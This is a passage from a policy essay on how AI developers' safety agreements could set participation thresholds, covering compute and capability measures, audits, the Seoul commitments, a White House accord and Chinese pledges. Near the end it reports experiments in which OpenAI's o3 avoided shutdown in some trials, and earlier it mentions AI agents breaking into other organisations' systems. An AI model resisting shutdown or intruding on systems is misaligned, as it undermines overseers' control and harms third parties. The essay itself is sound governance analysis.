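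(The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had combined a count with a share before either of them.)

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only if 44 specific states ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it has never entered into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. During the negotiations, India objected to a clause that made its ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect.

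Naming the parties that must join is the surest way to avoid binding only the careful ones, but it gives each named party a veto. If each of 44 states independently had a 2 percent chance of refusing, all 44 would ratify just 41 percent of the time. Four parties with a 10 percent chance of refusal each would all ratify 66 percent of the time. The test ban treaty also has no procedure for dropping a name. It only lets the states that have ratified meet to look for ways to speed up ratification by the others. An agreement among developers could use a short list and include a procedure for changing it.

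### What a share could measure

Calculating a threshold based on share requires a figure for every developer in the field, because non-signatories are part of the total. Non-signatories have no duty to report and may have reasons to mislead. One that wants the agreement to fail would overstate its size to shrink the signatories' share, while one that wants to free ride quietly would understate it.

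*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers like it because it is a single number that exists before release. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But only the developer knows the figure, and outsiders' estimates can be very inaccurate.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which discusses how developers might agree on limits. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed there that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. The figure covers both reinforcement learning and the earlier stage of training. *backslashN's Shortform*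 (2026) quotes the post as saying that many took "considerably less". Only days before, David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, had put leading models at roughly 10^27, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates developers' compute from outside, replied on the same page that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That is a fair defence of compute as a warning sign for the very largest training runs. It does not rescue compute as a way of weighing developers against one another. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models and had to revise the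 estimate downwards. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three about one of the most closely watched companies, a clause that turns on a few percentage points is unworkable without audits.

Developers could also manipulate the count. Modern chips do less precise arithmetic much faster, but each operation counts the same regardless of precision. A developer that keeps training an old model could report only the latest stage. The figure also goes out of date quickly. Nesov guessed that the new training methods of 2026 get about three times as much capability-producing work from the same compute.

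*Measured capability* is closer to what the drafter cares about, and anyone can test a released model. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, which its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses to track the field. But an index score cannot be turned into a share. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. There is also no natural zero. If two developers score 160 and 120, the first has 57 percent of the total. Subtracting 100 from both scores changes nothing about the models, but it raises the first developer's share to 75 percent. On Epoch AI's scale, rivals' scores are so close together that their shares would be nearly equal, and the threshold would in effect count developers.

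A score can still be used to decide which developers qualify, such as all those within ten points of the leader. Measurement error limits how precise this cutoff can be. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

Released models also reveal only part of what a developer has. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Usually only the developer can see this figure. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so other companies' figures will not be comparable until somebody builds a shared test set.

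Loss also misses many differences in capability. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, as Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's post, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A developer that wanted to look small could focus on reinforcement learning, whose effects loss does not measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could also cheat more crudely, since a highly capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score. They expect auditors to catch that, but think subtler cases, such as a change in what the model is trained to predict, could be hard even to classify as cheating.

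Loss can also change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A ranking by loss could therefore be useless within a year.

*Revenue* is the easiest measure to audit for a company that sells little besides AI. It is much harder to audit for Google or Meta, which build AI into products they sell for other reasons and can decide how much of the income to call AI revenue. Open-weight releasers may earn almost nothing from models that millions of people use, and a new company that only does research earns nothing at all. Revenue does capture leakage of customers, which makes it more suitable for an agreement to leave reasoning ungraded. That threshold should reflect how much of the world's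 AI work runs on the signatories' models, though the amount of text those models process for customers would measure this better than revenue. Revenue is less suitable for an agreement to slow down, which needs a measure of who could race ahead.

Chips are the best thing for the threshold to count. Manufacturers know whom they sell to, data centres are hard to hide, and building one takes long enough that chip counts go out of date more slowly than the other measures. The threshold should count all the chips a developer controls, whether owned or rented, because some leading developers rent much of their hardware from cloud companies.

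*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to do the accounting. Each company logs every job with its chip type and hours, converts the hours into a common unit such as the work of one Nvidia H100, and sorts the jobs by purpose. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would be reliable against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6 percent. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are that a company could use compute elsewhere and leave it out of its logs, or mislabel research as something harmless.

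All this assumes that auditors have access to developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. The evaluation group METR has already examined the company closely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Such redaction is less of an obstacle for a participation threshold than it sounds, because the auditor could keep each developer's figure private and certify only that the signatories together had met the threshold. The non-signatories' chips would still have to be estimated.

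### Eight developers under three rules

Suppose eight developers control these shares of the field's AI chips: A has 30 percent, B 22, C 16, D 12, E 8, F 6, G 4 and H 2. The drafter is choosing between a headcount of six, a share of 60 percent, and a list naming A, B, C and D. The table shows what happens if every developer that does not refuse joins.

| Who refuses | Six developers | 60 percent of chips | A, B, C and D by name |
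|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | In force, nobody pivotal | In force, nobody pivotal | In force; A, B, C and D pivotal |
| G and H | In force; all six members pivotal | In force, nobody pivotal | In force; A, B, C and D pivotal |
| A | In force, nobody pivotal | In force; B, C and D pivotal | Not in force |
| A and B | In force; all six members pivotal | Not in force | Not in force |

In the last row, the headcount rule binds six developers with 48 percent of the chips while the two largest keep racing. It also makes H, with 2 percent, as necessary as C. The share rule gives the small developers little weight, but once A refuses, the others have only 70 percent, and B, C and D can each block the agreement, as Russia could under Kyoto. Even the loss of D's 12 percent would take the total below the required 60. The named list gives A a veto from the start and lets E, F, G and H stay out without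 consequences.

Having no pivotal members also has a drawback, because any one member can then leave and free ride. If developers behave as in the joining game, membership under the share rule could shrink to A, B and E, who have exactly 60 percent, with C and D outside. Adding a minimum of six members would prevent that, but it would also create more ways to block the agreement, because a developer could do so by making either test fail.

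A better combination for this field might be any three of the four named developers plus any two others. No single developer could block the agreement by refusing to join. The weakest coalition this allows is B, C, D, G and H, with 56 percent of the chips. That is less than the share rule guarantees, and it may be too little for an agreement to slow development, because A could stay outside and take a large lead. It would be enough for a practice that is useful even with partial membership.

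Suppose the drafter instead measures compute by each developer's largest training run, and the shares are the same. A's run took 3 × 10^26 operations out of a total of 10^27. Then A finds methods that produce the same model with a third of the compute. Its run falls to 10^26, the total falls to 8 × 10^26, and its share drops from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. A's models are as good as before, but if A refuses to join, the others still have 87.5 percent. If B, whose share has risen to 27.5 percent, also leaves, the remaining 60 percent is enough for the agreement to take effect. A law covering only runs above 10^26 operations would also no longer apply to A. Given what Anthropic disclosed, the measure could realistically fail in this way.

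### Developers that appear after signature

Treaties mostly avoid the problem of newcomers by applying the threshold once. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end just because membership later falls below the number required for it to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto did not end the protocol. But a threshold protects against free riding only if the agreement lapses when a pivotal member leaves. If the condition applies only on the first day, a developer can sign, wait for the others to be bound and then withdraw. An agreement among companies should therefore specify whether its threshold continues to apply, and the threshold usually should continue to apply when the agreed practice is costly.

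If signatories must maintain a minimum share of chips, the agreement can lapse even though nobody has left it. Suppose A refuses to join and the other seven developers start with 70 percent. If a newcomer then builds a quarter as many chips as the whole field had, the signatories' share falls to 56 percent and the agreement lapses. A could deliberately cause a lapse by expanding from 30 units to 50, which would cut the others' share to 58 percent.

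Signatories could even end the agreement by complying with it. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company that cuts the part of its compute devoted to improving capabilities from 66 percent to 20. If the threshold measured that kind of compute, and all seven signatories made the same cut while A made none, their share would fall from 70 percent to about 41, which is below the threshold.

The drafter should fix the shares as of a date before signature and publish them in an annex, as Kyoto and Paris did with emissions. Nobody can then change the outcome by buying chips or by complying with the agreement. Whether the agreement stays in force should depend only on whether enough founding signatories remain, measured by those fixed shares. If a newcomer arrives, the parties should hold a review, and existing duties should stay in force during it.

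A fixed list of developers will miss newcomers, and a compute threshold may miss the efficient ones. An independent body could invite any developer to join on the same terms if it controlled enough chips or its best released model scored high enough. The body should count companies under common control as one, or a signatory could split itself into several members to meet a required number of signatories. Reviews would have to be frequent because the lead can change quickly. According to a note on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for a time after its progress sped up in 2024, then Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and took the lead. With a review every six months, the body would usually notice a newcomer before it led the field, though perhaps not before it had won customers from the signatories.

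## Pledges without a threshold, from Seoul to the White House accord

AI developers have mostly left participation thresholds out of their agreements, which avoids the question of what to count. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Both pledges bind each company from the day it signed.

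### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs grouped under three outcomes:

1. Signatories identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. They decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below it, and check how close each model comes.
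2. They hold themselves accountable, by assigning people and resources to the job and reviewing their own governance.
3. They are open with outsiders about how they do all this, except where openness would increase the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The most demanding promise comes under the first outcome. A signatory commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the model's risks below its limits. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon its best model while a rival released an equally dangerous one. The text has no clause on non-signatories, so a signatory gets no relief if an outsider pulls ahead.

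The signatories protected themselves in other ways. Each company sets its own risk limits, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that it has nothing to assess. The only firm deadline was the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Every signatory was to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, by then.

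### Who published a framework

Three of the sixteen companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the summit, MLex (2025) reported. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that March, with xAI's still a draft. The total remained twelve in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

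| Safety framework | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | – |
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | – |
| Nothing published by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

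IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts neither document as a framework for severe risks.

Most of the other six are the kinds of developer that drafters worry about. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax are the only Chinese signatories, and none published anything. Mistral, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi release open-weight models. Few of the six were close to the frontier, which may explain their failure to publish just as well as their nationality or business model does. Still, the companies that published by the deadline had little of the breadth that the two governments advertised in May 2024.

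Publishing a framework did not always fulfill the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first sixteen signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six of those ten must be the companies with no framework, so the other four, which included Meta and xAI, had published late or left something out. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus.

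The companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. The commitments contain no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists one update since publication, which added the four late signatories. In June 2026, two years after signing, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against building superintelligence, gave Mistral the lowest overall score. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair criticism of the scoring, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not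 published the framework it had promised.

### The promise to stop

Of the twelve company frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight included conditions for halting its development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. So fewer than a third of the twenty Seoul signatories had a written policy covering both parts of the most demanding promise they had made there.

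By July 2026, four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios noted that the institute's reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI, so their harsh verdict ("moving the goalposts") is unsurprising. But anyone can check the changes in the companies' published policies.

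The companies' Seoul promise was unconditional, but when it began to look hard to keep, some of them separately added a condition about their rivals, each in its own words. A participation threshold is also a condition about rivals, but the parties write it together before anyone relies on the promise, and everyone can tell whether it has been met. If a promise that is hard to keep is likely to become conditional anyway, it is better for drafters to agree on the condition at the start.

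A participation threshold would not have produced the missing frameworks, because all sixteen companies joined on the first day. If the commitments had required twelve signatures before binding anyone, they would still have taken effect on 21 May 2024, and Mistral would still have been free not to produce a framework unless missing a deadline had consequences.

### The White House accord

The second pledge followed a run of accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the Trump administration was under pressure to respond. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, and chief executives signed for the other five.

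The document is two pages long, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking other systems.
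2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. For now the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). It is unclear how they would do this, since none of the four layers gives one company a right to inspect another.

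Neither Mascellino's account nor the long extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) include a deadline, a condition that others join, or a clause on non-signatories. The extracts begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This principle is hard to reconcile with a conditional commitment, because a company responsible for its own technology cannot use a rival's conduct as an excuse.

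The accord goes further than Seoul on outside scrutiny. It calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to check that each company's controls are working. The Seoul signatories committed to having both outsiders and their own staff test their models for severe threats, but they only had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", in checking whether a company was following its own safety framework. The accord doesn't go as far as Seoul on halting work, since none of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model or stop training it.

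It is hard to say how much the accord requires its signatories to change. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six had already adopted several of its practices. But some of it was probably new, since as recently as July the Future of Life Institute was urging Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up a way to audit its safety framework.

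### Who is missing from the accord

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, so the accord brought in no developer that had not made a safety pledge before. Fourteen Seoul signatories are absent, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral. So are newer American companies such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. No Chinese developer signed, which leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, all of which release open-weight models. (Meta and Nvidia have released open weights too, so the accord does not exclude that kind of developer altogether.)

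The accord came out of a White House lunch, so companies missing from it did not necessarily refuse to join. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs had already complained about their position after the government agreed a voluntary framework with the largest developers in August and kept the details private. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the summit but only Zhipu signed, and the others' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. Some Chinese firms made separate commitments that December.

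The accord gained deadlines about two months after it was signed. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that task force officials met the same six companies in early December, and lists SpaceX as Musk's firm. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The exact date for the minimum standards, 31 January 2027, comes from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Meeting these dates will be the accord's first real test. Seoul's experience suggests that most of the six will produce something on time and that the quality will vary.

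### Why signature pledges ask for little

The joining game helps explain why both pledges leave so much to the companies. Each of its eight developers gives all eight, itself included, a benefit of 1 by adopting a practice. Suppose that signing also earns a company goodwill from customers and governments worth 0.5. Under a signature pledge, a developer's decision does not affect whether the others are bound, so it gains 1.5 by signing and will sign only if the practice costs less than that. Under a threshold of eight, its signature decides whether all eight adopt the practice, so it would accept any cost below 8.5.

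Competition further limits how demanding a signature pledge can be. In the earlier example with leakage, each adopter lost 0.25 to each outsider. Whatever the others do, a developer that signs gives up 1.75 in competitive position, because it stops taking 0.25 from each rival that has signed and starts losing 0.25 to each that has not. This loss exceeds the 1.5 it gains, so no developer would sign and comply, even if the practice were no burden in itself. Under a threshold of eight, leakage makes no difference, because no developer is outside the agreement.

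These figures assume that a company which signs also complies, but a company can sign, collect the goodwill and put off the work. The Midas Project's Jimmy Pham warned of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. A signature pledge makes this easier because the company gets much of the credit on the day of the announcement. *New voluntary commitments*, an early reaction to the Seoul text on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the pledge but observes that people pay almost no attention to what safety frameworks contain or whether companies follow them.

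A drafter who wants signatures without a threshold can ask for little, or can ask for a lot and let each company decide what it means. The accord mostly takes the first approach. The Seoul commitments used both, combining a document that was easy to produce with a demanding promise that each company could define for itself.

Compliance with such pledges is typically uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments made to the White House in 2023. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent.

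### The case for starting without a threshold

Signature pledges are quick to conclude. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed in 2026 to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI, about two months after negotiations began. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention had still not taken effect two years after it opened for signature. The comparison is a little unfair, because states were ratifying binding law and companies were agreeing to principles, but AI changes so fast that two years is a long time to wait for an agreement to take effect.

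The Seoul commitments were also useful. Nine companies without a framework before the summit had one ten months later. Some would probably have written one anyway, but a shared promise and deadline made it much easier for METR and the Midas Project to compare companies and name those that had done nothing. Publishing frameworks is useful even if not every company does it. Mistral has not published one, but that does not make another company's framework less informative.

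Voluntary practice can also become law, which then applies to companies that never signed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Legislators use companies' existing frameworks as a source and point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve. Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments hoped for this. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, saw it as a foundation for domestic regulation. Mistral, which ignored its Seoul deadline, has since signed the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary but helps companies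 show that they comply with EU law.

The alternative to an unconditional promise may also be no promise at all. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These are conditional commitments with a very high participation threshold and no written terms. The Seoul promise to stop was weak, but critics could hold companies to it and notice when they backed away.

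### The case against

A weak pledge can take the place of a stronger one. On the day of the White House accord, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and treated the matter as largely settled. If governments share Sacks's view, signing a weak pledge may let companies avoid a stricter rule. California legislated after the Seoul pledges, which is some evidence against this worry, but Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and the accord suits that position.

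Signing first and negotiating later also loses bargaining power. Before a company signs, the others can make its signature a condition of their own obligations. Afterwards they are bound whatever it does next, and it has already received credit for signing. The accord's December deadlines show that signatories can still add detail to a pledge already in force. But hiring an auditor does not put a company far behind its rivals, and there is no comparable example of signatories later accepting a measure that would, such as a limit on training, while competitors were not bound by it.

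The better choice therefore depends on how burdensome the practice is and how much of its value survives partial membership. Companies can publish a framework, hire an auditor and report accidents as soon as they sign, and a threshold would only delay this. A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is different, because some companies cited competitors' behaviour when they weakened it. A drafter could put both kinds of commitment in one agreement. The lighter duties would bind each company when it signed, and the promise to stop development would take effect only once the named rivals had joined. Signatories would also get some practice at inspecting one another's work before anything more demanding depended on it.

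## The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

Many of the Chinese developers absent from the Seoul list and the White House accord have signed a safety pledge in China. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, six promises with no participation threshold and no penalties. A threshold that includes China would be much easier to meet if drafters could count those signatures toward it.

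### Who issued it and who signed

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the ministry also guides the alliance and argues that its backing gives the promises particular weight in China.

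The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains the text of the pledge and the list of signatories. Six signatories are large technology companies or their affiliates: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Four are model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The rest are older AI and security companies (SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360) and two telecoms groups, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Several of these are far from the frontier, so a threshold based on the number of signatories would overstate the pledge's coverage of frontier developers.

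Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the 17. It may have joined later. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance published that January, counts 22 signatories but doesn't name the new ones. Moonshot's absence was not necessarily due to indifference, since its chief executive had spoken in June 2024 about the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. A drafter who wanted to count Moonshot would have to confirm that it had signed.

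### How the text compares with Seoul's

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams | Assign people and resources |
| Risk limits | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Define what level of severe risk is intolerable |
| Testing | Have experts attack each model before its release or update | Have staff and outsiders test for severe threats |
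| Data security | Guard against poisoned training data, encrypt operational data | Nothing specific |
| Infrastructure security | Run regular penetration tests, plan for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights |
| Open-source releases | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" | Nothing specific |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | The same, plus a safety framework by a fixed date |
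| Research | Study risks from agents and robots, share findings | Prioritise research on risks to society |
| Withholding a model | No promise | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the limits |

Some of the wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese companies promised more than the Seoul signatories on data and infrastructure security, and only they addressed open-source releases. The two texts also have different priorities for testing. The Chinese text focuses on a large model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test all of these without checking whether its model helps people build biological weapons.

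The Chinese pledge has no counterpart to the promise to withhold a model. Its closest equivalent is the "realistic safety risk baselines", but the signatories did not say what they would do if a model fell short of them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Chinese companies do sometimes promise to withhold a model, as Zhipu did in Seoul. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, stressed that companies "from China and the UAE" were among those committed, as quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

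Chinese law partly fills the gap. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government. Regulators get access to the model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. Concordia AI counted 238 registrations in 2024 and compares the process to a licensing regime. No American company needed state approval to launch a product under the Seoul commitments. But Chinese regulators mainly test for political content, discrimination and commercial violations. They check a model before the public can use it, while the Seoul promise also covers whether to develop it at all.

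### Why there are two pledges

Only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments when the organisers first approached Chinese companies. MiniMax and 01.AI signed them about six weeks after signing the Chinese ones. Singer sees this order as typical, because China often launches a domestic project before joining a similar international one, since ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy there. In 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

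Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would follow at the Paris summit, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did. The domestic pledge may have made it easier for those two to sign, but for DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others it has so far been a substitute for the Seoul commitments. Drafters may have to wait a long time for Chinese companies to sign a foreign text.

### What the companies disclosed

The pledge itself had no deadline. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT soon asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, and that the request cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks.

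In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, about four in five companies even when measured against the later total of 22 signatories. CAICT says the practices include team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods (ways of attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) and emergency procedures. None of the 12 frameworks from Seoul's 20 signatories came from a Chinese company. Chinese companies seem more willing to disclose their practices to a body close to their own ministry than through a British government web page.

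The disclosures were thin, however. The 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, an average of 2.4 each, for a pledge with six parts. It is also much easier for a company to describe a red-teaming method than to write down the risk at which it would stop. CAICT proposed in January 2026 that testing could help ensure the disclosures were true, so a drafter should treat them as self-reports.

### A second pledge or a work plan?

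On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented a revised text, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China AI Safety Commitments Framework, 2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. Its members describe it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The framework largely repeats the six commitments, but adds a promise to guard against misuse of AI in high-risk settings and a seventh commitment on international cooperation.

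*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called the framework a "second round of commitments" and described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from it. A reader commented below the article that this was highly misleading. According to the reader, the framework was only the alliance's follow-up work plan, so no company had signed it yet, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

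CAICT published the framework without a list of companies, so the absence of DeepSeek's name is not good evidence that DeepSeek had lost interest. CnAISDA's members launched the framework in their own name and promised to treat it as their code of conduct. CAICT set out the work plan separately, in an accompanying announcement, where it said it would put the framework into practice with "signing companies" through disclosure and testing.

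The December 2024 list matters more to a drafter than the 2025 framework. The framework contains a stronger promise on dangerous misuse, but no developer is known to have signed it.

### Frameworks and evaluations since then

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's safety framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing severe risks and tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues considered this a significant step forward, and noted that the lab had used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software. But Shanghai AI Lab was not one of the 17 signatories, and its framework does not bind any of them.

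CAICT works with more than 30 organisations to run its own safety benchmark, which has over a million test items. The benchmark initially covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics, and a 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks. CAICT also takes loss of control more seriously than the pledge's text might suggest. In its report, CAICT describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and says it is very uncertain whether future systems will act in line with humanity's core interests.

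### What the Chinese government has said

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for AI safety without accepting limits on development. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that disorderly competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable but neglected danger, and that China would not engage in reckless international competition. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping described AI as a driver of "shared prosperity and common security", as quoted in Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Yet the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, includes among its principles giving priority to "the innovative development of AI", and the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down.

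China made slow progress on a general AI law in 2024 and 2025. The government's work plan for 2024 described one as "under preparation", but in March 2025 the legislature committed only to more "legislative research", according to Concordia AI. The measures CAICT listed in January 2026, such as draft rules on ethics reviews and AI companions, were narrower. So a drafter could not assume that Chinese law would soon require what the pledge leaves out.

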